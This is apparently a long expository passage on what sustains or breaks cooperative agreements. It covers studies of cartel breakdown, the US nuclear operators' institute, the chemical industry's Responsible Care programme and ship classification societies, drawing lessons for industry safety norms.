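Paul Eckbo (1976), James Griffin (1989) and Valerie Suslow (2005) each classified the causes of breakdown in international cartels, most of which were legal where they operated. Levenstein and Suslow compared their results.

| Study | Agreements | Cheating or disagreement | Entry or substitutes | External shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 43% | 26% | 30% |
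| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% | none recorded |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 15% | 42% |

Griffin sometimes recorded more than one cause for the same breakdown, so his figures add up to more than 100 percent. Antitrust cases account for the remaining breakdowns in Suslow's data. Many of the external shocks were wars, and the Second World War alone ended more of Suslow's cartels than cheating and disagreement did.

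The column for cheating and disagreement combines two different problems, which Levenstein and Suslow use the industry histories to separate. Entry ended just over a third of the fifty agreements in those histories, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three.

An agreement that every member has kept can still break if costs, demand or the members' relative strength change and bargaining over new terms fails. Makers of bromine and tea fought price wars over such terms, and these wars had nothing to do with detecting cheats.

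Stigler may still be right about the temptation to cheat. Industries that could not control cheating may never have formed a cartel that left records, and many cartels that lasted spent a good deal on preventing cheating through joint sales agencies, audits or weekly reports.

The evidence on whether large customers break up cartels is mixed. Andrew Dick found that legal American export cartels dissolved sooner when they sold to more concentrated markets. But the citric acid cartel of the 1990s sold to Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble, and the vitamin cartel sold to Kellogg, and these buyers seem to have done little to break up either cartel. A large buyer may tolerate a cartel if the buyer pays less than its smaller competitors.

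### Compensation and punishment

Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010, final version 2011) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, longer than in most earlier samples. The study estimated how a cartel's features affected its chance of ending in a given year, if it had survived until then. It separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that ended in a "natural death".

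A cartel's end also counts as a natural death if a member volunteered a confession in return for leniency, because that too is a choice to defect. Shell, for example, applied for leniency over a wax cartel in March 2005, the month after a meeting at which the members could not agree on prices. If a firm already under investigation over one product reported a cartel in another, that counts as a breakup by the authorities. Even then, profit affected which cartels a firm reported. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, facing charges over vitamins, gave evidence about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices, and Monsanto, a large and growing methionine producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a second cartel, in the chemical methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

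A third of the cartels had a compensation scheme, which set in advance what would happen if a member sold more than its share. Usually that member had to buy the excess from members that had sold less. This removed much of the reward for overselling and also dealt with honest mistakes in forecasting demand. In a given year, cartels with such a scheme were 86 percent less likely to die naturally than otherwise similar cartels without one.

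Cartels that had retaliated against a suspected cheat had about four times the usual risk of breaking up. Retaliation was rare, at 19 percent of the sample, and often reflected a dispute about the terms. When one maker of insulated pipes rejected the terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader, prices in major markets fell by 20 percent. The cartel survived, but Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cartels that have to punish their members are not stable.

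Both estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 32 natural deaths. The reported statistics imply that compensation reduced the risk by about 40 to 97 percent and that retaliation multiplied it by 1.2 to 14. The study also counted a cartel as having a compensation scheme if it had one at any time. Cartels that survive longer have more time to devise one, so compensation looks more protective than it is. The same bias should make retaliation look protective too, so the finding that retaliation raised the risk is more convincing. It still does not show that retaliation causes collapse, since the cartels that retaliate are probably the ones already in trouble.

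These findings fit Green and Porter's reasoning better than their prediction of price wars. Firms want to avoid a price war over a false alarm, so they seek better information and agree on milder remedies. All 81 cartels held meetings in person. Four-fifths exchanged figures on sales, production or prices, and the same proportion assigned members their own customers or territories.

### Members in trouble and economies in recession

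In the 81-cartel study, a cartel's risk of natural death was 3.4 times as high in years when at least one member did not earn enough to cover its interest payments. Such a firm gives little weight to future profits, as Paramount and RKO did in 1933. Stronger rivals may also stop cooperating, because a price war could drive the weak firm out for good.

Short-term market interest rates had no detectable effect on the same cartels. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) identified 524 cartels that the US Justice Department had prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They had enough information to analyse 247, which lasted 5.6 years on average. The results were nearly the reverse of the earlier ones, as breakups were more common when long-term interest rates, minus inflation, were high, and financial strain had no significant effect.

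Different measurements may explain the conflict. Most of the American firms were private companies that did not publish accounts, so the study used figures for listed companies in the same industry, which may be a poor guide to a particular cartel's weakest member. The longer period also included much larger swings in interest rates. But prosecutors ended many of these cartels, and a wave of enforcement in the 1980s coincided with high real interest rates, so the link with interest rates could partly reflect the timing of enforcement. Together, the two studies support the idea that impatience breaks agreements but leave it unclear whose impatience matters most.

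Surprisingly, recessions did not significantly change the chance of a breakup in either study. One estimate for the international cartels, at the edge of statistical significance, suggests slightly more breakups when world output was above its trend, which would fit Rotemberg and Saloner's argument about booms. The American data showed no such effect.

A recession is public knowledge, so a firm whose sales fall during one can blame the recession rather than suspect its rivals of cheating. That fits Green and Porter's model, in which price wars follow shocks that firms cannot see. The finding is also compatible with the models of Rotemberg and Saloner and of Haltiwanger and Harrington, in which cartels adjust their prices without breaking up. One study of American highway construction found that average bids fell when employment rose, as the theory of booms predicts, an effect that a researcher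 looking only for breakups would have missed.

The finding is evidence against using the machine makers' numbers to forecast what usually happens. Their test is all or nothing, and their discount factor is barely high enough to sustain the agreement. Most cartels that survive long enough to enter a sample are probably more patient or more flexible than the machine makers.

National recessions are also a poor measure of demand for a particular product. The export cartels Dick studied were more likely to end during downturns in export prices that they could have anticipated. A British government survey in the 1940s found cartels unstable in industries prone to violent economic changes and steady in those making matches, electric lamps and quinine. The size of the shock also matters. Suslow found that economic volatility shortened the lives of cartels between the world wars, a period that included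 the Great Depression. Levenstein and Suslow point out that the shocks during the period of the 81-cartel study were not on that scale.

### The cartels nobody caught

Most of the recent evidence comes from cartels that authorities discovered, and these may not be typical. Some researchers expected discovered cartels to be shorter-lived than others, because discovery ends them early. Levenstein and Suslow expected the opposite, because a cartel that collapses within months may never attract attention.

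Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, show that neither follows automatically. Suppose every cartel has the same chance c of collapsing in a given year and, if it does not collapse, the same chance d of discovery. Investigators then catch the same proportion of cartels at every age, so the discovered ones are a fair sample. Average life for both groups is

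1/(c + d − cd).

If c is 10 percent and d is 8 percent, about 17 percent of cartels end each year and they last 5.8 years on average.

The sample of discovered cartels is biased when cartels differ in how easily they collapse or are found. In a hypothetical example, half of cartels have a 50 percent chance of collapsing each year and half have a 5 percent chance. Investigators find 10 percent of those still running each year but never find one that has already collapsed. The true average life is 4.4 years, but the discovered cartels average 6.3, because most of the fragile ones collapse before anyone finds them. If cartels differ mainly in how easy they are to find, the sample instead understates average life, because investigators catch the conspicuous ones early. Harrington and Wei estimate that the overall bias is modest and that a cartel has about a 17 percent chance of ending each year.

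That figure combines collapse with discovery, and data on cartel lifetimes alone cannot separate the two. Other researchers had mistaken a similar figure of about 15 percent for the chance of getting caught. A legal agreement faces no risk of discovery, so with a 10 percent chance of collapse, its average life in the example would be ten years instead of 5.8.

Among legal cartels, American export associations, which Congress exempted from antitrust law in 1918, had a median life of 5.3 years. Japanese export cartels, which their government actively supported, lasted an average of ten years. The comparison is rough because the two groups sold different goods in different decades, but it suggests that help with enforcement prolongs an agreement more than permission to cooperate does.

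### From fixed prices to safety tests

None of these samples consists of safety norms, and some of the findings apply to such norms better than others. Outsiders probably threaten safety norms too, though for a different reason. A cartel attracts new rivals by making the industry more profitable. A safety norm raises its members' costs, which gives outsiders less reason to enter but leaves members less able to compete with a rival that skips the tests. Members also cannot safely buy up competitors or cut off their supplies, as some cartels did, because antitrust law would treat that as anticompetitive, whatever its purpose.

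Compensation is harder to apply to agreements on testing. A citric acid producer that sold a hundred tonnes too many could buy a hundred tonnes from a rival, but a manufacturer cannot undo the sale of an untested machine. It could pay for a recall or for independent testing if the members had agreed on this beforehand, but they would first have to find out that it had skipped the test. Rivals can detect a price-cutter fairly quickly from sales figures, while they may not lose any sales that they can trace to a missing test.

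Being legal gives a safety norm a clear advantage over a cartel. In the 81-cartel study, cartels that relied on a trade association had about a fifth of the usual risk of collapsing on their own but two and a half times the usual risk of being broken up by authorities. The association helped members communicate and settle disputes, but its records also helped investigators. Firms with a lawful safety standard can use an association openly, publish their test results and hire outside auditors.

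## Nuclear and chemical self-regulation after major accidents, 1979 to the present

The American nuclear and chemical industries each set up a safety program after a disaster at one company's plant damaged the whole industry's reputation. Nuclear operators let people from other companies inspect their plants, while chemical manufacturers at first reported on themselves. Both programs have lasted for decades, but that doesn't show that they changed how companies behave. Researchers have been able to answer that question better for chemicals than for nuclear power.

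### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A presidential commission under John Kemeny investigated. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists four themes that the scholar Joseph Rees found in the commission's recommendations: involving senior managers, setting shared standards, learning from experience and treating plant operation as a profession.

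The companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, though no law required it. Ideastream Public Media (2002) described its authority as "quasi-regulatory" and said the industry had granted it partly to head off tighter federal rules. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known account of the institute, judged it a success. The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at the worst plant could ruin the owners of the best.

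The institute sends teams to every American nuclear plant. The teams include experienced operators, some on loan from other companies, who watch the staff at work and compare what they see with good practice elsewhere. The institute then grades each plant and gives its findings to the managers in confidence.

The grades matter because chief executives see one another's. In a closed session at an annual conference, the institute shows them a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told the same publication that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units in Michigan but knew less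 about two coal-fired units in Ohio. Chief executives embarrassed in front of their peers can also improve their plants, because they control the maintenance budgets.

Wildberg's cloth inspectors were supposed to reject bad cloth even when neighbours or relatives had made it, but they usually didn't. The nuclear institute reduced this problem in several ways. Ellis, a retired admiral who ran it, said its strengths included a chief executive from outside the industry, technical staff who had done the work themselves, and a board willing to criticise fellow operators.

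Confidentiality lets managers admit a weakness without giving the plant's opponents material to use against it, so inspectors probably learn more. But it also prevents customers, neighbours and investors from checking whether the grades are fair or whether a bad grade led to repairs.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can impose penalties that the institute cannot. It licenses reactors, enforces minimum rules and can shut a plant. The institute aims for a higher standard, and the NRC relies on some of its work, such as accrediting training programs.

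The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute needed that support. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had already criticised the plant repeatedly in private without getting the changes it wanted. In early 1988, with the plant still closed and its owner losing money every day, the institute bluntly blamed the company's senior management, again in private, and the two top executives soon left.

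### Why operators pay for one another's accidents

A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also ties the operators together financially. In 2002, each reactor needed $200 million of its own liability insurance. If an accident had caused more public damage than that, the operators of all 103 reactors would have split the excess equally per reactor, up to about $88 million for each one, according to the Cato Institute.

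Suppose an accident caused $1.23 billion of damage. The plant's own insurance would pay the first $200 million, and the remaining $1.03 billion would be split among all reactors at $10 million each. A company with five well-run reactors would owe $50 million for an accident it had no part in. The company responsible would owe the same $10 million for the reactor that caused the accident, though it would also bear the loss of the plant. Sharing the cost weakens a careless operator's reason to prevent damage to the public, but it gives every other operator a reason to watch that company closely.

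Operators had more reason to fear that another accident would close their plants than to fear their shared liability for one. The nuclear commentator Devanney argues that this liability is why the industry created the institute, but the timing fits poorly because operators already shared it before Three Mile Island. In 1979, the most they could owe was $5 million per reactor.

Insurance may better explain why nobody leaves the institute. Devanney also claims that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He strongly criticises the NRC and admires the institute, so his claim needs some caution, but insurers would plausibly want an inspection. If he is right, membership is voluntary only in theory, because a reactor cannot legally operate without insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, recommends a specialised insurer for catastrophic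 AI risks, ideally owned jointly by the developers it insures.

Insurers and the regulator help keep every American nuclear plant in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, much as a town's authority once kept craftsmen in a guild. The institute's effect is hard to measure because researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. Plants also changed under new federal rules after Three Mile Island, and the effect of those rules is hard to separate from that of the institute's inspections.

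### Half the reactors change hands

Electricity deregulation offers a different kind of test. Until the late 1990s, most American reactors belonged to local utilities that faced little competition, and state regulators set their prices to cover costs plus a return. Then many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that the three largest companies had come to control a third of nuclear capacity.

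The safety norm now faced both new plant owners and a changed market. The new owners had not owned these plants during the Three Mile Island accident. They sold power at market prices and kept whatever they saved on maintenance, so some policymakers feared they would cut corners.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that changed owners with reactors that stayed under price regulation. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same years. If, for example, unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of 0.2 a year, the difference between the two declines. The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

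Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved at the reactors that changed owners. They had fewer initiating events (unplanned shutdowns or power changes that signal a malfunction), fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates accounted for differences in technology and size, but Hausman acknowledged that they were imprecise because such events are rare.

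The sold reactors were also producing more power. Davis and Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation raised operating efficiency by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Reactors that run for more hours have more chances for something to go wrong, so even a constant number of events would have meant fewer per hour of operation.

Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money. A reactor costs a great deal to build but little to run, so its owner earns a large margin on each unit of electricity sold. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to operate, a day's shutdown costs the owner $480,000, and a year's costs about $175 million. A regulated utility could often recover much of that loss by charging customers more, but an independent producer has to bear it, so careful maintenance is more valuable to the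 independent producer.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the data on initiating events. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal.

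The effect depends on two years of data, so it is weak evidence that new owners made reactors safer. But the replication did not find that they made reactors more dangerous, and it did not cover fires, enforcement or radiation. The most reasonable conclusion is that measured safety did not get noticeably worse when half the industry changed owners. This is informative because a norm that depended on the original owners' memories of 1979 should have weakened.

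But the comparison does not isolate the institute's contribution, because both groups of reactors belonged to it and both answered to the NRC. Hausman thinks the result depends heavily on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, since that threat makes poor safety expensive. She also points out that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that frequent minor events may be an imperfect guide to it.

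She also warns about plants that are about to close. An owner with one year of operation left has little future profit to lose, so a repair that pays for itself over five years is no longer worth making. In repeated-game terms, the owner has a very low discount factor. Inspections and peer pressure would be most needed at this stage, but the owner would no longer care what its peers thought.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

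The prospect of losing money during a shutdown can also discourage an owner from looking for problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, cooling water seeped through cracks in the fittings on top of the reactor vessel. The water evaporated and left boric acid, which ate into the steel. In March 2002 workers found a cavity in the vessel's lid that left only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

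Signs of damage were visible by the refuelling stop in 2000, when Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, showed the NRC's resident inspectors a picture of rust and boric acid on the reactor lid. In 2001 the NRC asked plants of this type to check for cracks and prepared an order for Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year. FirstEnergy objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002.

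*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force concluded the damage was preventable. The task force found that FirstEnergy had not paid enough attention to safety problems, that the NRC had failed to put together what it knew, and that the NRC, FirstEnergy and the industry had all failed to follow up on experience at other plants. Boric acid had damaged two other reactors in 1987. Passing on such lessons was one of the main jobs the industry had given its institute, so the failure to follow up reflects badly on the institute as well as on FirstEnergy.

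The institute's own report was confidential until someone leaked it to the *New York Times*. In it, the institute blamed FirstEnergy for putting production ahead of safety and warned other operators that the same problem might exist elsewhere in the industry. The report is evidence that the institute could be frank with its members after a near-disaster, but also that twenty-three years of inspections had not settled the conflict between production and safety.

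Davis-Besse was one near-disaster among about a hundred reactors, which does not prove that the norm had collapsed. The plant did not release dangerous radiation, and no American reactor has melted down since 1979. But it had passed repeated checks by two organisations, and the corrosion continued for years. Each set of inspectors may have taken some comfort from knowing that the other was also checking.

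Two years later an industry group, working with the institute's staff, published INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. The NRC did not declare FirstEnergy's organisational problems fixed until 2009. The institute suffered no lasting loss of standing. In May 2026 it appeared with the NRC as joint preparer of the agency's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, and it wrote the section on what the industry does to keep its plants safe.

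### A chemical code without inspectors

In December 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Investors marked down the shares of the plant's American majority owner, Union Carbide, and of other chemical companies. In opinion polls, many Americans said they would be "far better off without the chemical industry at all".

Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, explains why chemical companies were so exposed. They sell mostly to other manufacturers, so people hear about their accidents but don't notice the products made with their chemicals. Drug companies also make hazardous chemicals, and side effects kill many patients, but people notice when a medicine helps them. The drug industry saw no need for a similar code.

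Chemical manufacturers responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which their trade association made a condition of membership. Its codes covered pollution, chemical transport and relations with local communities, and mostly let each company decide what was suitable. The distribution code, for instance, called for measures "appropriate to the risk level".

The program had no deadline at first. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the results to a consultant, who gave the association only the members' combined results, so neither the association's board nor rival companies knew which members were behind. Sugar Institute refiners had known far more about one another's weekly deliveries than chemical companies knew about one another's safety programs.

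The association gradually became stricter:

- In 1994 it offered members an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community.
- In 1996 it set the end of 1999 as the deadline for adopting every practice, and began giving the names of slow companies to a committee of its board.
- In 1998 it required each company to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress.
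- In June 2000 the board decided to rank its 191 members on parts of the code and send the ranking to all of them.

The optional review checked whether a company had a management system, such as a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. Some companies reportedly resigned when the association pressed them to improve. The association said it had never expelled a member.

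A trade association depends on its members' fees, so it has reason to hesitate before punishing them. Lenox adds that members have to accept any punishment voluntarily. The chemical industry's 2000 ranking resembled the one that nuclear executives faced, but a chemical executive at the bottom could take his company out of the association.

### Which companies joined and what they emitted

King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cut their emissions no faster than non-members and tended to be dirtier than other firms in their line of business. A few of the larger, cleaner companies also joined.

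Besides adverse selection, Lenox suggests a problem that insurers call moral hazard: a company may take less care once it has joined. If an accident leads to a lawsuit, the company can tell the court that it followed the same practices as its competitors, even if its own performance was below average.

Responsible Care might have attracted dirtier companies because it lacked penalties, or because chemicals are a dirty business. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programs and concluded that an association could avoid attracting the worst performers if it had explicit penalties, such as a real prospect of expulsion. Four programs in different industries can't show this conclusively, but the finding fits the chemical association's experience, since some members left when it began to press them.

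Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001, before Responsible Care required outside certification. They compared plants whose owners belonged to the program with statistically similar plants whose owners did not, and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to the comparison plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the gap equals roughly three and a half years of that decline.

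This result is stronger than that of King and Lenox, who could rule out a clear benefit but could not reliably show harm. But correcting for the choice to join is difficult, and a hidden difference between members and non-members could explain part of the gap. The data also came from the companies' own reports to the government. If Responsible Care persuaded members to measure their emissions more thoroughly, they would have looked dirtier than they were. Even so, the reporting effect would have to be large for these findings to be evidence that the early program cut pollution.

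### Why companies stayed

*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) used ten years of data on the chemical industry to examine why companies might stay in a self-regulation program even if membership did not make them cleaner and outsiders also benefited from a better industry image. The data supported the explanation that members stay to keep alive a program that helps the entire industry, including companies outside it, over the explanation that they stay for a benefit only members receive, such as the approval of customers.

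A simple calculation shows how that could work. Suppose the program's survival is worth V to the whole industry and a company receives a share s of that value. Membership costs the company c, and its departure would raise the chance of the program's collapse by p. It stays if

p × s × V ≥ c.

Let V be 1,000 and c be 2. Suppose a company has 10 percent of the industry and its departure would raise the chance of collapse by 30 percentage points. It would expect to lose 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 30 by leaving, which is more than c, so it stays. A company with a 0.5 percent share whose departure would raise the chance by 1 percentage point would expect to lose only 0.05, so it leaves or never joins. This matches Lenox's description of the non-members as mostly small firms or firms with little chemical production.

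The inequality does not show whether pollution will fall. A large company can sustain the program by paying its fees and adopting the codes on paper, while putting off expensive changes at its factories. Its emissions need not fall unless someone can detect the delay and penalize it. The motive that sustained Responsible Care therefore gave members little reason to make the improvements the program was meant to produce.

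Investors seem to have valued the program anyway. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites research suggesting that it raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern. If so, the companies got much of the reputational benefit they wanted, even though the studies of the program's early years found no matching environmental benefit.

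### Outside certification

The association at first resisted King and Lenox's findings, by King's account, and then changed the program. It appointed new leadership, required outside auditors to verify that members followed the standards, and created a process for helping or disciplining those that did not. King credits the research with a direct part in these reforms, but he co-wrote it and may be inclined to view the outcome favorably.

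There is less evidence on what followed than on the early years. In 2005 King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. That is encouraging, but the study appeared too early to reflect much experience with compulsory certification, and a company willing to adopt such a system might have reduced its waste without an audit.

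Certification is also limited by what auditors examine. An auditor who confirms that a company has a plan for chemical spills has not confirmed that the plan works. BP's record in the oil industry shows how much safety on paper can differ from safety in practice. The company reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999, but in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that BP had measured and rewarded the prevention of everyday injuries while neglecting the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. It had also sought budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again in 2005.

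### Few firms, fixed sites and a strong regulator

A sceptic could say that nuclear power was simply easier to govern. It had few companies, its plants could not move, and a powerful regulator watched them. The two programs did differ in many ways at once:

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care in its first decade |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every US nuclear plant | About one in nine firms in King and Lenox's sample |
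| Who checked | Teams that included people from other operators | The company itself, with an optional outside review from 1994 |
| Who saw the results | Managers, and chief executives of rival companies | At first only a consultant |
| Cost of leaving | Possibly loss of insurance, and closer attention from the regulator | Loss of association membership |
| Evidence on conduct | No decline after half the reactors changed owners, but no comparison with non-members | No faster improvement than non-members, and possibly slower |

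Having few firms probably helped self-regulation, but it was not enough. Nash describes the chemical, oil and forestry industries as dominated by a few very large firms. The oil industry's trade association launched an environmental code in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska. The code did not prevent the failures at Texas City or the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 workers. The research on cartels also found that larger groups often lasted as long as smaller ones.

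The fact that nuclear plants cannot move explains even less, because chemical factories and refineries do not move either. What inspectors can learn on a visit matters more. Ellis noted that nuclear plants use essentially the same technology and have no trade secrets to protect, so an operator from one plant can quickly understand another and learns nothing that would hurt its owner. Chemical companies may make different products by secret processes, which would give them good reason to keep rivals' engineers out.

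Nuclear utilities also competed less than most companies, as Ellis pointed out, because they served separate regions. That gave them less reason to hide good ideas from one another. Deregulation weakened this advantage, yet the measured safety record held up. Competition in electricity is unusual, though, because a reactor that runs well takes few sales from other reactors, which are also cheaper to run than the coal and gas plants they compete with. Two chemical companies selling the same solvent compete directly for customers.

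The strongest argument for scepticism about self-regulation is the role of the government regulator, and reactor licensing provides some evidence for it. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares American reactors by how long the government took to review their applications for an operating licence. Reactors with longer reviews had fewer reportable safety events once they were running. The link persisted under many alternative tests, but it might still reflect some other feature of the reactors or their owners.

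Inspection quality also varies. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC tends to send its less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised the staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. They estimate this would save the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue, a large sum to derive from such a small change. Still, the result suggests the institute's own visits do not fully make up for weaker federal inspection.

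People who wanted to copy the institute disagreed about how much its success depended on government authority. In 2010, Claims Journal credited chief executives and private peer review rather than federal authority. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, wanted a similar body for offshore drilling but said it would have to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", as reported in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). His commission concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* that the industry would not reduce its risks adequately without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not reduce them as far as possible.

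Peach Bottom supports Reilly's position, because the institute prevailed there only after the regulator had shut the plant. Davis-Besse supports the commission's second point, because the NRC had the power to close that plant but delayed using it. A strong regulator also does not fully explain the difference between the two industries. By 1980 chemical managers felt that federal environmental officials were practically running their business. But those officials had no arrangement with the trade association like the NRC's with the institute, and no regulator or insurer made a chemical company's right to operate depend on its standing in Responsible Care.

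## Ship inspection, DNA synthesis and bank climate pledges, 1980s to 2026

No single government controls ship inspection, DNA synthesis or banking, so norms of restraint in these markets had to hold even though firms or their customers could leave. A shipowner can usually hire a different inspector, whereas the owner of an American reactor cannot choose a more lenient regulator. A laboratory can order synthetic DNA from another country, and a bank can resign from a climate alliance.

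### Inspectors who work for shipowners

A classification society writes technical rules for building and maintaining ships, inspects ships against those rules and certifies the ones that pass. Insurers rely on the certificates because they rarely see the ships themselves. Governments rely on them too, because the country where a ship is registered must enforce international safety rules and many countries lack the inspectors. According to The Maritime Executive, international conventions let these countries delegate the work, and most delegate it to a classification society.

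Shipowners pay the classification societies that inspect their ships. A society that refuses to certify an unsafe ship may therefore lose the customer to a more lenient competitor, but the norm of self-restraint requires it to refuse anyway.

Suppose a surveyor finds that an old tanker needs $1 million of new steel. If the society insists on the repair and the owner leaves, it loses a fee of perhaps $50,000. The owner saves $1 million if another society will pass the ship as it is, and would gladly pay that society double the fee to avoid the repair.

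The industry calls this kind of switch "class hopping". The University of Greenwich notes that owners of substandard ships tend to avoid the better societies, and that the choice of society often affects the type or cost of their insurance. Insurers therefore provide some outside enforcement, but a higher premium may still cost the owner less than the steel work.

The shipping slump of the 1980s made leniency more attractive. Owners had ordered huge numbers of tankers in the early 1970s, and the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979 then reduced the trade those ships were built to carry. By the mid-1980s many ships earned little more than their running costs. An owner will spend $1 million on steel for a tanker that clears $3 million a year, but not for one that clears $200,000 and may be scrapped in two years, because the repair would never pay for itself. Hausman warned that nuclear plants near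 the end of their lives pose the same problem.

The societies were short of money too, because they earned fees from approving designs and supervising construction, and few owners were ordering new ships. Each existing customer therefore mattered more to them just as customers had more to gain from leaving. It is hard to say how many owners switched for this reason, since ships can also change societies when they are sold or when an owner wants one society for the whole fleet. But by the early 1990s some insurers and oil companies were sending their own surveyors to ships that already held valid certificates, which suggests that they no longer trusted the certificates.

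### Quality audits and transfer rules

Seven leading societies formed the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 1968, according to IACS's *Classification Societies Key Role* (2022). In the early 1990s IACS introduced a quality certification scheme, which it has required of every member since. Auditors check that a society has a proper system for managing its own work. They can watch a sample of inspections but can't check every ship themselves, a weakness the scheme shares with the certification of chemical companies under Responsible Care.

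The association also acted directly against class hopping. By 2009 it had a Transfer of Class Agreement, under which a member may not accept a ship until the owner has carried out the repairs that the previous society demanded. In the example, the tanker's owner would still have to pay the $1 million repair bill before joining a new society, so switching would save nothing. Like the compensation schemes of long-lived cartels, the agreement removes the gain from defection, so members don't have to punish anyone afterwards.

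The agreement has two gaps. The new society inherits only the defects that the old one recorded, so an owner who expects a strict inspection can switch societies before it happens. The agreement also binds only members. Maritime Page reports that the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, lists 190 organisations that may inspect ships for governments, though a substantial number currently work for none.

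The rules of IACS members still cover more than 90 percent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage, according to IACS's *Classification societies* (2022). Large ships count for more in that figure, so the share of ships outside the association is probably bigger than the share of tonnage. But if an owner moves to an outside society, cargo insurers may charge more and some charterers may refuse the ship. The pressure to stay comes mostly from these customers and very little from the association itself.

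### The Erika, the Prestige and European law

In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. The Italian society RINA, a member of IACS, had certified the ship. It had moved to RINA in 1998 from Bureau Veritas, another member. In November 2002 the *Prestige* broke up off north-west Spain and spilled more than 50,000 tonnes. The American Bureau of Shipping, also a member, had inspected it that May.

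Both ships were old, and both disasters happened years after the quality audits began. They show that an owner could get a certificate for a ship in dangerous condition from within the association, though two wrecks among tens of thousands of ships are too few to judge how careful the average inspection was.

French judges convicted RINA over the *Erika* pollution, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. That same year, an American appeals court rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping because Spain had not shown that the society had been reckless. A classification society therefore could not be sure that a careless inspection would cost it much in court.

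European law supplied a more predictable penalty. In 1994 the European Union set common criteria for societies that inspect ships on behalf of its member governments, and it tightened them in 2001, after the *Erika* sank. A 2009 regulation allowed the European Commission to fine a society or withdraw its recognition, and required recognised societies to set up an independent body to assess their quality systems. A society that loses recognition cannot work for any EU government, and its other customers would certainly learn of the loss. IACS could expel a member, but it had no comparable power over the member's business.

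But the Commission investigated under European competition law whether IACS was unfairly keeping out smaller societies. In 2009 IACS agreed to admit applicants by objective criteria and to give outsiders access to its technical work. The Croatian Register of Shipping became the twelfth full member in May 2011 (Hansa, 2011).

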